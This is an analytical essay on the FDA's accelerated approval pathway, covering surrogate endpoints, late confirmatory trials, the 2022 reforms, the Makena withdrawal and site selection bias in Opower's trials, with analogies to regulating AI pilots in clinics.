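The FDA created accelerated approval in response to AIDS. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) recount in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* that the usual trial standards were holding up treatments for people with fatal illnesses. A trial that counts deaths can take years, while a blood test can show much sooner whether a drug is suppressing a virus. The FDA's rule let it approve drugs based on the quicker result, but required the company to "study the drug further, to verify and describe its clinical benefit". The agency still quotes that requirement in its draft guidance, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025).

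Congress has since written the terms into law, in the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*. The FDA can approve a drug for such a disease if the company shows that the drug affects a surrogate measure, such as tumour size, that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The FDA must also consider how severe and rare the disease is and whether other treatments exist. In return, the company must usually run a confirmatory study, which in most cases is a randomised trial. If the study verifies the benefit, the FDA grants full approval. If the study fails, or the company does not pursue it with due diligence, the FDA may withdraw its approval.

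Accelerated approval lowers the standard of evidence for only part of the company's case. The company must still show the drug's effect on the surrogate with the "substantial evidence" that the statute requires for every drug. But it can use laboratory biology, population studies or other evidence that falls short of a well-controlled trial to argue that the surrogate predicts the benefit. For an AI system like Utah's, the equivalent would be solid proof that doctors agree with the software, plus a plausible argument that agreement keeps patients safe.

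The evidence about the surrogate can be weak too. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) note in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* that the trials behind accelerated approvals often have few patients and no control group. Small trials also reveal little about rare side effects. By the rule of three, a trial of 100 patients with no case of liver failure is consistent with a rate of up to 3%.

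### What a surrogate can miss

As Kaltenboeck and colleagues explain, a useful surrogate must predict how the outcome changes after treatment. Correlation with the outcome is not enough. Patients whose tumours shrink may live longer partly because they were healthier to begin with, in which case a drug that shrinks tumours will not necessarily extend life. Cholesterol meets the requirement for heart disease, and the FDA accepts it for ordinary approvals without a further study. Accelerated approval is for surrogates that have not yet met that requirement.

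A reasonable surrogate can be a poor predictor of whether a drug helps patients, as happened with Alzheimer's disease. Many researchers believed that amyloid plaque in the brain damages neurons, so clearing it should slow the disease. Companies tested eight plaque-clearing antibodies in large randomised trials. The drugs cleared plaque well, but only two showed any sign of slowing patients' decline.

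Even with a sensible surrogate, someone has to decide how large an effect is enough. Eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, makes the body produce a shortened form of a muscle protein that patients lack. Key FDA staff thought protein levels would have to reach at least 10% of normal to make a benefit reasonably likely, but this threshold was never binding. In the trials, levels stayed below 1%. The FDA approved the drug anyway in 2016, and its maker, Sarepta, was still selling it a decade later without having confirmed a benefit.

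Surrogates also measure only the hoped-for benefit. If a drug shrinks a tumour but poisons the patient, the tumour scan will show only the shrinkage. This was part of the problem with Avastin, which the FDA approved for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it delayed tumour growth. It did not extend patients' lives, partly because more of them died from the treatment. In a confirmatory trial, a safety board watches the interim results and can stop the study, but patients who get the same drug on prescription have no such board.

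### The record since 1992

In *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2022), the inspector general's office at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) counted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and the end of 2021, of which 104 still had incomplete confirmatory trials. Of those 104, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date, and four were between five and nearly twelve years late. The other two-thirds were not overdue, but the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on the 18 drugs with overdue trials.

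Counting overdue trials does not establish whether the drugs worked. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined this for cancer, which accounts for most accelerated approvals. It counted each use of a drug separately, because the FDA can approve one drug for several cancers. Of 129 such uses, 46 were approved from 2013 to 2017 and so had at least five years for their confirmatory trials.

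The FDA had converted 29 of the 46 drug uses (63%) to full approval, but only 20 (43%) had been shown to help patients live longer or have a better quality of life. Of the rest, 19 had failed to show an improvement and seven had no results yet. At least nine drug uses therefore gained full approval without a proven benefit. Leaving out the seven without results raises the success rate to 51%, which is a fairer measure of the drugs, but 43% is fairer for judging the programme because patients were taking all 46.

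Naci and colleagues studied a larger and slightly later group of 90 cancer drug uses that received accelerated approval from 2012 to 2020, and followed the results until November 2024. The FDA had converted 51 of them to regular approval, and 25 of those 51 had evidence of longer survival. Their test is stricter because it doesn't count better quality of life as a benefit.

A third analysis, *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (2025), covers 167 cancer drug uses over three decades. The proportions are similar across the three analyses, but their samples overlap, so they are not independent confirmations.

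| Analysis | Cancer uses | Full approval | Withdrawn | Still awaiting a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 46, approved 2013–2017 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Naci and colleagues | 90, approved 2012–2020 | 57% | 18% | 26% |
| *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* | 167, approved 1992–2022 | 61% | 19% | 20% |

### Full approval without longer life

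A drug can gain full approval without evidence that patients live longer or better, because the confirmatory study may also measure a surrogate. Suppose a drug receives accelerated approval because it shrinks tumours. Its maker then runs a randomised trial that measures progression-free survival, the time before the cancer grows or the patient dies. If the drug lengthens that time, the FDA may accept this as a verified benefit, even if patients live no longer.

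This is common. Naci and colleagues found that 26 of their 51 conversions relied on surrogates. Liu and colleagues found the same for 29 of 48, and according to the American Association for Cancer Research's summary, *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), seven drugs were converted on tumour shrinkage alone. The evidence used to convert those seven was much the same kind as the evidence behind their accelerated approval.

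The FDA is at least consistent in accepting surrogate endpoints. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, a 2026 news report from a society of regulatory professionals, describes a study of two decades of adult cancer approvals. Most were regular approvals that extended an existing drug to new uses based on surrogates, with no accelerated stage. A company that confirms an accelerated approval with a surrogate is therefore often meeting the same standard its competitors met at the outset.

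A useful drug might also fail to show longer survival because of how its trial was designed. Many trials let patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug once their cancer grows, which is kind to the patients but narrows the difference between the groups. Other trials are too small to detect a modest gain. The drugs without a proven survival benefit therefore include some that do not extend life and some whose trials could not show whether they do.

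That defence does not cover a confirmatory trial that fails on its main measure. Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne, won accelerated approval in 2023 for boys aged four and five who could still walk. In the confirmatory trial, treated boys improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale and boys on placebo improved by 1.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. The FDA converted the accelerated approval to full approval for patients who could walk, citing secondary measures such as time taken to stand up. It also extended accelerated approval to patients who could not walk.

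*Here's How FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway Has Evolved Since '24* (Anbil, 2026) reports that three review teams and two senior officials had advised against this and thought the secondary findings might be due to chance. After two patients who could not walk died of liver failure, the FDA asked Sarepta to suspend distribution. In November 2025, the agency removed that group from the label.

A broader review suggests that such episodes are a minority. HHS OIG's *How FDA used its accelerated approval pathway raised concerns* (2025) examined 24 drugs and raised concerns about three. The FDA approved all three despite doubts among its own reviewers or outside advisers, and for two it considered analyses that the company had not planned in advance. Two of the three have since left the market, and the third's confirmatory trial is late.

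Conversion also ends most of the FDA's bargaining power. Edward Cliff, one of Liu's co-authors, said in a press release quoted by AACR that after conversion it is harder to get further trials finished on time and to withdraw the drug. Liu told RAPS, when discussing a study of non-cancer drugs, that companies have "limited incentives to study clinical outcomes because there is a chance" of a negative result.

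### Why the studies run late

Under accelerated approval, a company can sell its drug while the confirmatory study is unfinished. A company that expects a good result has reason to finish the study quickly, since full approval makes the drug's place on the market more secure, but one that fears a bad result gains another year of revenue for each year the study is delayed.

The timing of results fits this explanation. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025), Tibau Martorell and colleagues examined cancer drugs that had moved from accelerated to full approval. Drugs that extended survival took a median of 2.15 years to win full approval, and the rest took 3.70. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be 'cautionary sign'* (2025) draws the natural lesson in its headline. But better drugs would finish first even if every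 company worked at the same pace, because a large benefit shows up sooner and in fewer patients than a small one. Under either explanation, a long delay is a bad sign for a doctor choosing a treatment.

Enrolment is the other difficulty, and early approval makes it worse. A patient who can get the drug from any specialist has little reason to join a trial that might assign them a placebo. Companies can get around this by testing the drug at an earlier stage of the disease, for which it is not yet sold. The trial then fills up, but its results don't fully settle whether the drug works at the stage for which the FDA approved it.

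Folotyn, a lymphoma drug, ran into several of these problems. The FDA approved it in 2009 with no confirmatory trial under way, and it became part of standard care, which left fewer patients willing to enrol. Its first owner sold the product without ever settling on a dose for use with other drugs. The current trial is due to finish in 2030, 21 years after approval. The inspector general also identified new owners and changing standards of care as common reasons for delay, according to Medical Economics' *FDA accelerates drug approvals but then some follow up trials lag*.

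The FDA allowed more than five years for 34.2% of the confirmatory trials it required after approving cancer drugs based on trials without a comparison group, according to *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (2026). Patients and doctors can therefore wait more than five years for the results of a trial that is on schedule, so counts of overdue trials understate the wait.

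### What Congress changed in 2022

The FDA's advisers voted against ordinary approval of Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, because the evidence that it helped patients was too weak. In 2021 the agency gave it accelerated approval because it cleared plaque, and three of the advisers resigned. Congress responded with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022.

Under that law, the FDA must set the conditions for a confirmatory study by the day it approves the drug, which can include the protocol, enrolment targets and a completion date. The FDA may refuse approval until the study is under way. Companies must report their progress about every 180 days instead of once a year. If a company fails to pursue its study with due diligence, for example by missing those conditions, the FDA can withdraw the approval through a faster procedure. The company still gets notice, a meeting and a written appeal,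 and the public can comment. The company also gets an advisory committee if it asks for one and none has already advised on the matter.

Companies have contested only three proposed withdrawals. Under the old procedure, withdrawing Avastin took 11 months and withdrawing Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, took 30. Pepaxto, a treatment for multiple myeloma, was off the market seven months after the FDA proposed its withdrawal under the new procedure. That is encouraging, but it is only one case, and Avastin's withdrawal took only four months longer.

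The FDA may require a confirmatory trial to start before approval, but it does not have to. KUNC's *The FDA recently gained more leverage over pharmaceutical companies* (2023) includes the criticism that the law mostly permits the FDA to act without requiring it to. The agency's draft guidance of January 2025 narrows that discretion somewhat. The FDA says it generally intends to withhold approval until the confirmatory trial has a realistic completion date, has enrolled its first patients, and has made enough progress to suggest that it will finish on time. Where approval would make recruitment especially hard, the agency may want every patient enrolled beforehand. An earlier draft, from December 2024, went further. In it, according to RAPS, the FDA said it would not consider accelerated approval if an adequate confirmatory trial was not feasible. But guidance does not bind the agency, and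 in May 2026 Anbil reported that the FDA had still not published a final version.

The January draft also allows exceptions, mainly for rare diseases. Stealth BioTherapeutics makes a drug for Barth syndrome, which affects fewer than 150 living Americans. The company had planned to fund its confirmatory trials by selling a voucher for faster FDA review that it would receive when the drug was approved. The FDA approved the drug in September 2025 and gave the company until early 2026 to start enrolling. A small AI company could similarly argue that it can afford a proper study only once it has customers. Even if the company is sincere, patients or users would depend on the finances of a business that may not survive. Richard Pazdur, who led the FDA's cancer centre, raised this concern about poorly funded drug companies in Pink Sheet's *US FDA says confirmatory trials should start before accelerated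 approval*.

### Whether the delays have shortened

Companies are starting their confirmatory studies earlier. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes* reports that of 11 new drugs given accelerated approval in 2023, ten had confirmatory studies under way or finished. The exception was a vaccine for a tropical disease. An early start seems to help, since FDA data show that cancer drugs reached full approval nearly two years sooner if the trial was already running. Part of that gap is automatic, because a trial that starts earlier tends to end earlier. The companies that started early may also have been richer or more confident in their drugs.

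The change may be smaller than it looks. Healio reports that 79% of the 102 cancer uses in Tibau Martorell's study already had a trial running before accelerated approval, and all of those approvals date from 2022 or earlier. The sample includes only drugs that later received full approval, so the share among all accelerated approvals was probably lower.

The number of overdue studies has apparently fallen. Dardouri and DiStefano, in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, found 24 overdue confirmatory requirements in January 2026. Half were less than about five months late, seven were more than a year late, and the longest delay was 59 months. This count isn't directly comparable with the inspector general's 35, because the inspector general counted drug applications with at least one late trial, while the newer figure counts individual requirements. The many withdrawals since 2021 may also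 have shortened the list, since a withdrawal can remove a late study without anyone finishing it.

Trends in the time to a decision are no clearer. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis in which the average time to full approval for cancer drugs fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024. AACR reports that it rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years between 2013 and 2017. Grouping drugs by the year of accelerated approval can make recent ones look quick, because a drug approved in 2022 can count as converted by 2024 only if the decision took two years or less, and the slower cases are still pending. Both analyses find that withdrawals have become faster, but the same problem affects those figures.

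A proper test of the 2022 law would follow everything approved since then for at least five years, so nobody can complete one before about 2028. For now, the evidence supports only the conclusion that the FDA can get companies to start their studies sooner by making approval depend on doing so.

The accelerated approval reforms do not cover the many other studies that companies owe after approval. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) describes Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, which the FDA approved in 2021 on condition that its maker run a safety study of 300 patients. By the autumn of 2025 the study had enrolled 21. Meanwhile the FDA had identified dozens of cases in which the drug was possibly or probably linked to liver damage, one of the harms the study was supposed to examine.

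### The case for the programme

Supporters of accelerated approval can point to drugs that worked. It brought patients early HIV drugs sooner, and also imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one form of leukaemia. Merck credits it with making the cancer drug Keytruda available about three years earlier. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that cancer drugs approved this way had added a total of 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022.

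Naci and colleagues made a more detailed estimate for Medicare, which insures older Americans. They used insurance claims to count the people who received each drug before the FDA's final decision, and survival results from the trials to model how much longer those people lived. About 179,000 patients gained some 76,000 years of life in total, an average of roughly five months each. But three drug uses accounted for 68% of the gain, while 41 of the 90 uses produced none and four shortened patients' lives. The extra cost to Medicare was $20.1 billion.

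The estimate credits the programme with all the life gained between accelerated approval and the FDA's final decision, so if a drug works, a late confirmatory trial makes the benefit of early access look larger. Without early approval, that trial might have enrolled faster and finished sooner. In one version, the researchers capped early access at 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial. The cost per year of life gained fell from about $263,000 to $179,000, because drugs that did not work also spent less time on the market.

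Supporters also argue that some failures are unavoidable if approval is to be fast, and FDA officials have encouraged lawmakers to expect them, according to Citeline's *US FDA Tries To Shape The Accelerated Approval Reform Narrative*. They are right, because if every drug later proved beneficial, the FDA would almost certainly be making patients wait too long. The people Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed often named Avastin as an example of the system working. Four further trials found no benefit in breast cancer, the FDA moved to withdraw that use in 2010, and the withdrawal was final by the end of 2011 despite an appeal. The FDA now withdraws approvals more readily, with 25 cancer uses withdrawn since 2021 compared with six between 1999 and 2021. Doctors do not always wait for the formal decision. Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of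 accelerated approval*, reports that prescribing fell once a confirmatory trial came back negative.

This defence depends on the studies being finished, because a failed drug can't be removed until someone discovers the failure. About 30,000 of the Medicare patients took drugs for uses that were later withdrawn. Failed drugs can harm patients as well as waste money. Oxbryta, a sickle cell drug approved in 2019, stayed on the market until 2024, when further data linked it to more of the painful crises it was meant to prevent and to a higher risk of death.

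The defence of accelerated approval is strongest for the patients it was designed for, who have a grave illness and few other treatments. Someone with months to live may reasonably prefer an unproven drug to a proven one that arrives too late. A patient who can renew a blood-pressure prescription has much less to gain from an unproven drug.

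## Makena's failed confirmatory trial and slow withdrawal

Makena went through every stage of accelerated approval, including a contested withdrawal. It was a weekly injection of a synthetic form of progesterone, a hormone that helps sustain pregnancy. Doctors gave it to women carrying one baby who had previously gone into labour too early. The FDA approved it in February 2011 because it seemed to reduce preterm births (those before 37 weeks). The agency withdrew it in April 2023, four years after a much larger trial found no benefit.

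### A striking result in 463 women

The approval relied on a single trial, which Meis and colleagues published as *Prevention of recurrent preterm delivery by 17 alpha-hydroxyprogesterone caproate* (2003). A publicly funded research network ran it at 19 American university hospitals, giving the drug to 310 women and a placebo to 153. Of the women on the drug, 36.3% gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9% of those on placebo. The trial's safety board recommended stopping early because the result was so good. Stopping early can exaggerate a drug's effect, because a board is most likely to stop a trial when chance has made the drug look better than it is.

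The rate of early birth in the placebo group was very high. According to the FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER’s Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022), the researchers had planned the trial expecting 37% of untreated women to give birth early, which was about the rate among the women who took Makena.

If the drug did nothing, a gap this wide would appear in fewer than one trial in 1,000, so an unlucky placebo group alone is not a satisfying explanation. The women may also have been at unusually high risk. A single hospital, at the University of Alabama, enrolled 27% of them, and in 2006 both FDA staff and the agency's outside advisers worried that the results might not apply elsewhere.

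The advisers also voted 16 to 5 that preventing births before 37 weeks was not an adequate surrogate for healthier babies, though most accepted earlier cut-offs. The FDA accepted the 37-week measure only in its third review, after new research showed that babies born just a few weeks early also face higher risks. The agency also asked how many babies died or had serious complications. The rate was 11.9% with the drug and 17.2% without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

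The FDA deferred these doubts to the confirmatory trial. No site could enrol more than 15% of the women, so that none would contribute as large a share as Alabama had in the earlier trial. At least 10% of the women had to come from the United States and Canada.

### PROLONG

The confirmatory trial, PROLONG, enrolled 1,708 women at 93 centres in nine countries between 2009 and 2018. *17-OHPC to Prevent Recurrent Preterm Birth in Singleton Gestations (PROLONG Study)* (Blackwell, Gyamfi-Bannerman and colleagues, 2020; first published online in October 2019) reported the results. The two main outcomes were birth before 35 weeks and the one the FDA cared about, the share of newborns who died or had one of five serious complications.

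| Outcome | Makena | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Birth before 35 weeks (main outcome) | 11.0% | 11.5% |
| Death or serious complication in the newborn (main outcome) | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| Birth before 37 weeks (the basis for approval) | 23.1% | 21.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The FDA calculated slightly different figures for newborns, 5.4% and 5.2%, with the same conclusion.

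The drug's owners designed, paid for and ran PROLONG, and several of its authors worked for AMAG, the company that owned Makena when the trial ended. Regulators normally worry that a developer's own trial will make its product look better than it is. In this case, the company had to argue that its own trial was misleading and that the earlier one, run by a public network, was right.

### The company's case against its own sites

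AMAG, and later Covis, which bought AMAG, argued that PROLONG had recruited the wrong women. Of the women in the trial, 36% were from Russia, 25% from Ukraine and only 23% from the United States. In the first trial, 59% of the women were Black, while in PROLONG 87% were white and nearly all were married or living with a partner. Preterm births were less than half as common in PROLONG's placebo group as in the first trial's. The companies argued that if most of the women were at low risk, the trial could easily have missed a benefit for women at high risk.

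The FDA replied that the women in PROLONG were closer to typical American patients. In his *Final Closing Summary* at the 2022 hearing, Peter Stein, who directed the agency's Office of New Drugs, compared PROLONG with American data on women who had already had a preterm birth. In broad groups of these women, an estimated 17% to 26% would have another. The highest figure he listed was 37%, for Black women in Georgia who had previously delivered before 32 weeks. The placebo rate in PROLONG was 22% overall and 28% among American women, while the first trial's was 55%, far above even the Georgia figure.

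The agency also checked whether the drug worked better in women at higher risk, as it should have if the company's explanation were right. It found no such pattern in either trial. Even women in PROLONG with three or more risk factors did no better on Makena than on placebo.

The two sides also disagreed about whether PROLONG was large enough. Blackwell and colleagues called it underpowered, meaning too small to detect a real effect reliably. They estimated that, with so few early births, it would have needed 3,600 women to test the effect on births before 35 weeks and 6,000 to test the effect on newborns. The FDA answered that PROLONG had a 90% chance of detecting a 30% reduction in births before 37 weeks, roughly the reduction in the first trial. Both calculations can be right, because they concern different outcomes. But PROLONG's results for births before 37 weeks made any reduction of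 more than 12% unlikely. The company's calculation therefore helps Makena less than it seems to, since the FDA had approved the drug because of a reduction of about a third in those births.

A better version of the company's argument is that the trial may have missed the women at highest risk. Many American doctors were already prescribing the drug when PROLONG began, and few major medical centres joined a trial that might give their patients a placebo. Blackwell and colleagues suspect that doctors steered the women at highest risk away from the trial and towards the drug. Nobody can check this, because the trial did not record how many women declined to take part. The FDA noted that most of the American participants had enrolled before the 2011 approval, but this only partly answers the argument, since the drug was already in common use by then.

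If the suspicion is right, easy access to the drug damaged the study meant to test it. An AI developer that sold its system widely during a follow-up trial could have the same problem, because the clinics most eager to use it would have no reason to accept a comparison group.

### Choosing sites after seeing the results

The company also looked for a group of women in PROLONG for whom the drug had worked. In one analysis, it kept only the American sites with at least ten women enrolled and early births in at least 20% of the placebo group. At those sites, Makena appeared to cut births before 35 weeks by 48%.

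The FDA objected that the company had chosen these cut-offs after seeing the data. The cut-off for the placebo group is the worse of the two, because it can make a useless drug look good. Suppose a site has twelve women, eight on the drug and four on placebo, and every woman has a 20% chance of an early birth whichever she takes. The site qualifies if at least one of the four women on placebo gives birth early, which happens with probability:

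1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59

Across all such sites, the early birth rate on placebo is 20%. The sites that fail to qualify are exactly those where that rate was zero, so among the rest it averages 0.20/0.59, or about 34%. Nobody selected the sites by their results on the drug, so the early birth rate on the drug is still 20%, and the useless drug now seems to prevent about two in five early births.

By the time of the hearing, Covis was relying on a different group, 87 of the 1,708 women, and on a new outcome, the time from joining the trial to giving birth. *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023) records the FDA's complaint that this outcome counted stillbirths and miscarriages the same as live births. Covis itself described the analysis as a source of hypotheses. That is fair, and a reason to run another trial, but Covis wanted to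 keep selling the drug to a narrower group of patients in the meantime.

### An argument that works in both directions

Covis treated the first trial's university hospitals as representative and PROLONG's sites as odd, while the FDA did the opposite. Neither side was entirely consistent. The FDA knew about Alabama and the 55% when it approved Makena in 2011, and decided that neither was serious enough to prevent accelerated approval. It gave them far more weight once it wanted the drug withdrawn. The company had gone ahead with a trial that recruited largely abroad, and would presumably have cited PROLONG's nine countries as a strength if the trial had succeeded.

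Almost any two sets of sites differ in some way, so anyone who dislikes a result can blame a difference between them. A developer can use this argument to defend a favourable early pilot against a bad follow-up, and a critic can use it just as easily to dismiss the pilot. The argument is sometimes correct, since a product can work for one population and fail for another, but it needs evidence that the difference affected the result.

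The Makena dispute suggests what that evidence could be. If two trials disagree because they enrolled different types of patients, then within each trial the product should work better for the type more common in the successful trial. Outside data can also show which trial's patients are more like future users. The FDA had the stronger argument on both points. It also helps if someone raised the objection before the second trial's results came in, as the FDA's advisers did in 2006 when they questioned the first trial.

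None of this explains why the first trial went so well. One member of the 2022 advisory committee said "we're basically back to square zero", and Witten agreed that PROLONG had not proved the drug ineffective. The FDA did not need that proof to withdraw the drug, because its rules require substantial evidence that a drug works for it to stay on the market. Many AI pilots lack an equivalent rule. If a regulator has to prove harm before it can restore a safeguard, the requirement stays relaxed after an inconclusive follow-up study.

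### Four years from the result to the withdrawal

| Stage | Length | Who bore the cost | How the company could prolong it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval (February 2011) to PROLONG's result (March 2019) | 8 years | Patients and whoever paid for the injections; the company paid for the trial | Finish the trial late |
| Result to the proposal to withdraw (October 2020) | 19 months | Patients and payers | Propose other studies |
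| Proposal to the hearing (October 2022) | 24 months | Patients and payers, plus FDA staff preparing the case | Request a hearing and more time, dispute documents |
| Hearing to the decision (April 2023) | 6 months | Patients and payers | File further arguments, offer to leave later |

The trial was originally due in 2016, but according to RAPS, that deadline moved back two years. After the result, an advisory committee voted 16 to 0 in October 2019 that PROLONG had not verified a benefit to newborns, but only 9 to 7 for withdrawal. The FDA then took almost a year to propose withdrawing the drug. Meanwhile, AMAG suggested confirming the benefit by comparing women who had taken Makena with women who had not, without randomly assigning them. The FDA rejected this because the two groups would differ in too many other ways.

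AMAG requested a hearing nine days after the proposal, then got an extension and submitted its evidence by early December 2020. The FDA took more than eight months to grant the hearing and another 14 months to hold it, partly because the two sides argued over documents and procedure. The hearing request alone was enough to keep the drug on sale for two more years. Regulators elsewhere can suspend first and argue afterwards, as California did with the driverless-car company Cruise within weeks of a crash.

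During this time, each woman could receive up to 20 injections in a pregnancy. The drug's known risks include blood clots and depression. Some doctors acted before the FDA did, and the company told the hearing that use of the treatment had fallen by 45% since PROLONG's publication. The FDA also argued that keeping an ineffective drug on the market probably discouraged work on better ones.

Some people doubted that withdrawing Makena would help patients. It was the only drug approved to reduce the risk of preterm birth, which is especially common among Black women. At the hearing, a speaker for the Preterm Birth Prevention Alliance argued that evidence from American women of colour should count for more than a failed trial among white women in Europe. This was the strongest moral argument for keeping the drug, but it depended on Makena working better for Black women, and the FDA found no sign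 of that in either trial.

Covis also proposed running a new placebo trial while the drug stayed on sale. The FDA expected the trial to take at least another ten years because so few women would enrol. The committee's patient representative said that if someone offered her a place in a trial while Makena was on sale, "I would find a way to get it." The committee voted 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on the market during a new trial.

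In March 2023 Covis offered to withdraw the drug voluntarily, but Citeline's *End Of An Accelerated Approval Odyssey* reports that the company wanted 21 weeks to wind down. That would have let current patients finish their courses and Covis sell its remaining stock. The FDA's drug centre told Pink Sheet that a formal order would be more certain than a promise to withdraw the drug later, and would remove the generic versions at the same time. The FDA (2023) withdrew Makena and its eight generics as of 6 April. Fortune (2023) called it the first time the agency had formally forced such a drug off the market. The FDA had earlier removed only one of Avastin's uses.

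### What the 2022 law would have changed

Congress reformed accelerated approval in December 2022, too late for Makena. Witten notes that the new withdrawal procedure did not apply if the FDA had already proposed withdrawal.

The law's best-known provision would have made no difference to Makena even if it had been in force from the start. It lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and PROLONG enrolled its first patient 15 months before Makena was approved. To change the outcome, the FDA would have had to require that the trial be almost fully enrolled, as its draft guidance contemplates for some drugs. That might have kept Makena off the market for years, though judging by PROLONG's results, patients would have lost little.

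The new withdrawal procedure would have helped more. There would have been no hearing, and the company could not have insisted on a second advisory committee, because one had already advised on Makena in 2019. If Makena had been withdrawn as quickly as Pepaxto, which left the market seven months after the FDA proposed withdrawing it, it would have been gone in about May 2021, nearly two years earlier than it was. But the new procedure would not have shortened the 19 months before the proposal, because it does not make the FDA start sooner.

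Experts disagreed about how much the reform would achieve. In *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* (Craven, 2023), Joseph Ross of Yale said it made such delays less likely. Daniel Aaron, a legal scholar, was less sure and thought the new procedures were still lengthy. He also pointed out that the law does not stop the FDA from approving another drug on weak evidence when the need is great. A law-firm commentary on JD Supra expected companies to still have ample opportunity to propose alternatives before a withdrawal.

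A faster withdrawal procedure also depends on the FDA's willingness to use it. Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, missed the main measure in its confirmatory trial, yet the FDA expanded its approval and narrowed it only in 2025, after two patients had died. Elevidys had secondary results that leaned in its favour, while Makena's showed almost no difference. But both companies asked the FDA to look past a failed main outcome, and the law left the agency free to agree for Elevidys and refuse for Makena.

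## Results from early sites in home-energy trials and a sepsis alarm

There were only two trials of Makena to compare, so each side could blame the other's recruitment sites. The record is much fuller for Opower, a company that tested the same energy-saving programme in 111 randomised trials. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, used these trials to check how well results at the early sites predicted results at the later ones.

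### Opower's first ten sites

Opower's two-page letter compares a household's electricity use with that of its 100 nearest neighbours in homes of similar size, and suggests ways to use less. Electricity companies pay Opower to send the letter to some customers and withhold it from a random control group. By February 2013 the trials covered 8.6 million households, about one in 12 in the United States. The letters were much the same everywhere and very few people opted out, so the trials were about as clean as field experiments get.

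At the first ten sites, with some 508,000 households, the home-energy letters cut electricity use by 1.67% in the first year. At the next 101 sites they cut it by 1.26%, so the early result overstated the later savings by about a third. Each of the first 11 sites saved at least 1.34%, but 67 of the next 100 saved less than that, and the 46 sites that started after January 2012 averaged 1.05%. Journalists had meanwhile reported consistent savings of around 2%.

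The first ten trials were sound. The letters did cut energy use by 1.67% in those places, and a bigger trial there would have produced the same estimate more precisely.

The control groups still prevented a larger error than the one from relying on early sites. When Allcott ignored them and compared energy use at the first ten sites before and after the letters began, adjusting for the weather, he got a saving of 2.92% instead of 1.67%. An AI pilot at hand-picked clinics with no comparison group is exposed to both errors.

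### Why the early partners were different

Opower's founders started with people they knew, then cold-called other electricity companies, and talked to between 50 and 100 companies to sign up the first ten. The ones that agreed tended to serve richer and more environmentalist areas, where customers also responded more strongly to the letters. For-profit companies mostly waited until others had shown that the programme worked, or until states tightened their conservation rules. Their customers saved less, perhaps because they took less notice of what the company sent them.

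Companies also tended to start with their heaviest users, who have the most to cut, and to add other customers if that went well. Each new site at the same company saved about 0.09 percentage points less than the one before.

Only this last practice was a deliberate attempt to choose the sites where results would be best. Opower's president told Allcott that at the start nobody knew whether the programme would work at scale, let alone where it would work best. A developer can therefore have a badly skewed set of sites without having cherry-picked them, so a regulator who asks only about cherry-picking will miss much of the problem.

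Allcott also describes two large trials in the 1990s that tested an operation to clear a narrowed artery in the neck. They accepted only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates. The operation did well in the trials and its use nearly doubled, but other researchers found that death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials. For some patients at those hospitals, drugs might have been the better choice.

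### How large the bias is

Site selection bias has a simple formula. Let *t* be the effect at a site, such as its energy saving or its rate of harm. Let *S* be 1 if the developer selects the site and 0 if it does not. The pilot average is the mean of *t* over the selected sites, written E[*t* | *S* = 1]. Because *S* is zero everywhere else:

E[*St*] = P(*S* = 1) × E[*t* | *S* = 1]

The covariance of *S* and *t*, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is by definition:

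Cov(*S*, *t*) = E[*St*] − P(*S* = 1) × E[*t*]

Substituting the first line into the second and dividing by P(*S* = 1) gives the gap between the pilot average and the true one:

E[*t* | *S* = 1] − E[*t*] = Cov(*S*, *t*) / P(*S* = 1)

Unusual sites do not bias the estimate if what makes them unusual is unrelated to the effect, because the covariance is then zero. The number of patients or users is not in the formula, so collecting more data at the same sites does not reduce the bias.

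Suppose an AI system could be used in 20 equally busy clinics. At ten of them it harms 1 patient in every 10,000 uses, and at the other ten it harms 5, so the true average is 3 per 10,000. The developer picks eight low-harm clinics and two high-harm ones, so the pilot's harm rate is (8 × 1 + 2 × 5)/10, or 1.8 per 10,000. In the formula, E[*St*] is 18/20, or 0.9, and the covariance is 0.9 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.6. Dividing by 0.5 gives −1.2, which is the pilot's rate minus the true average.

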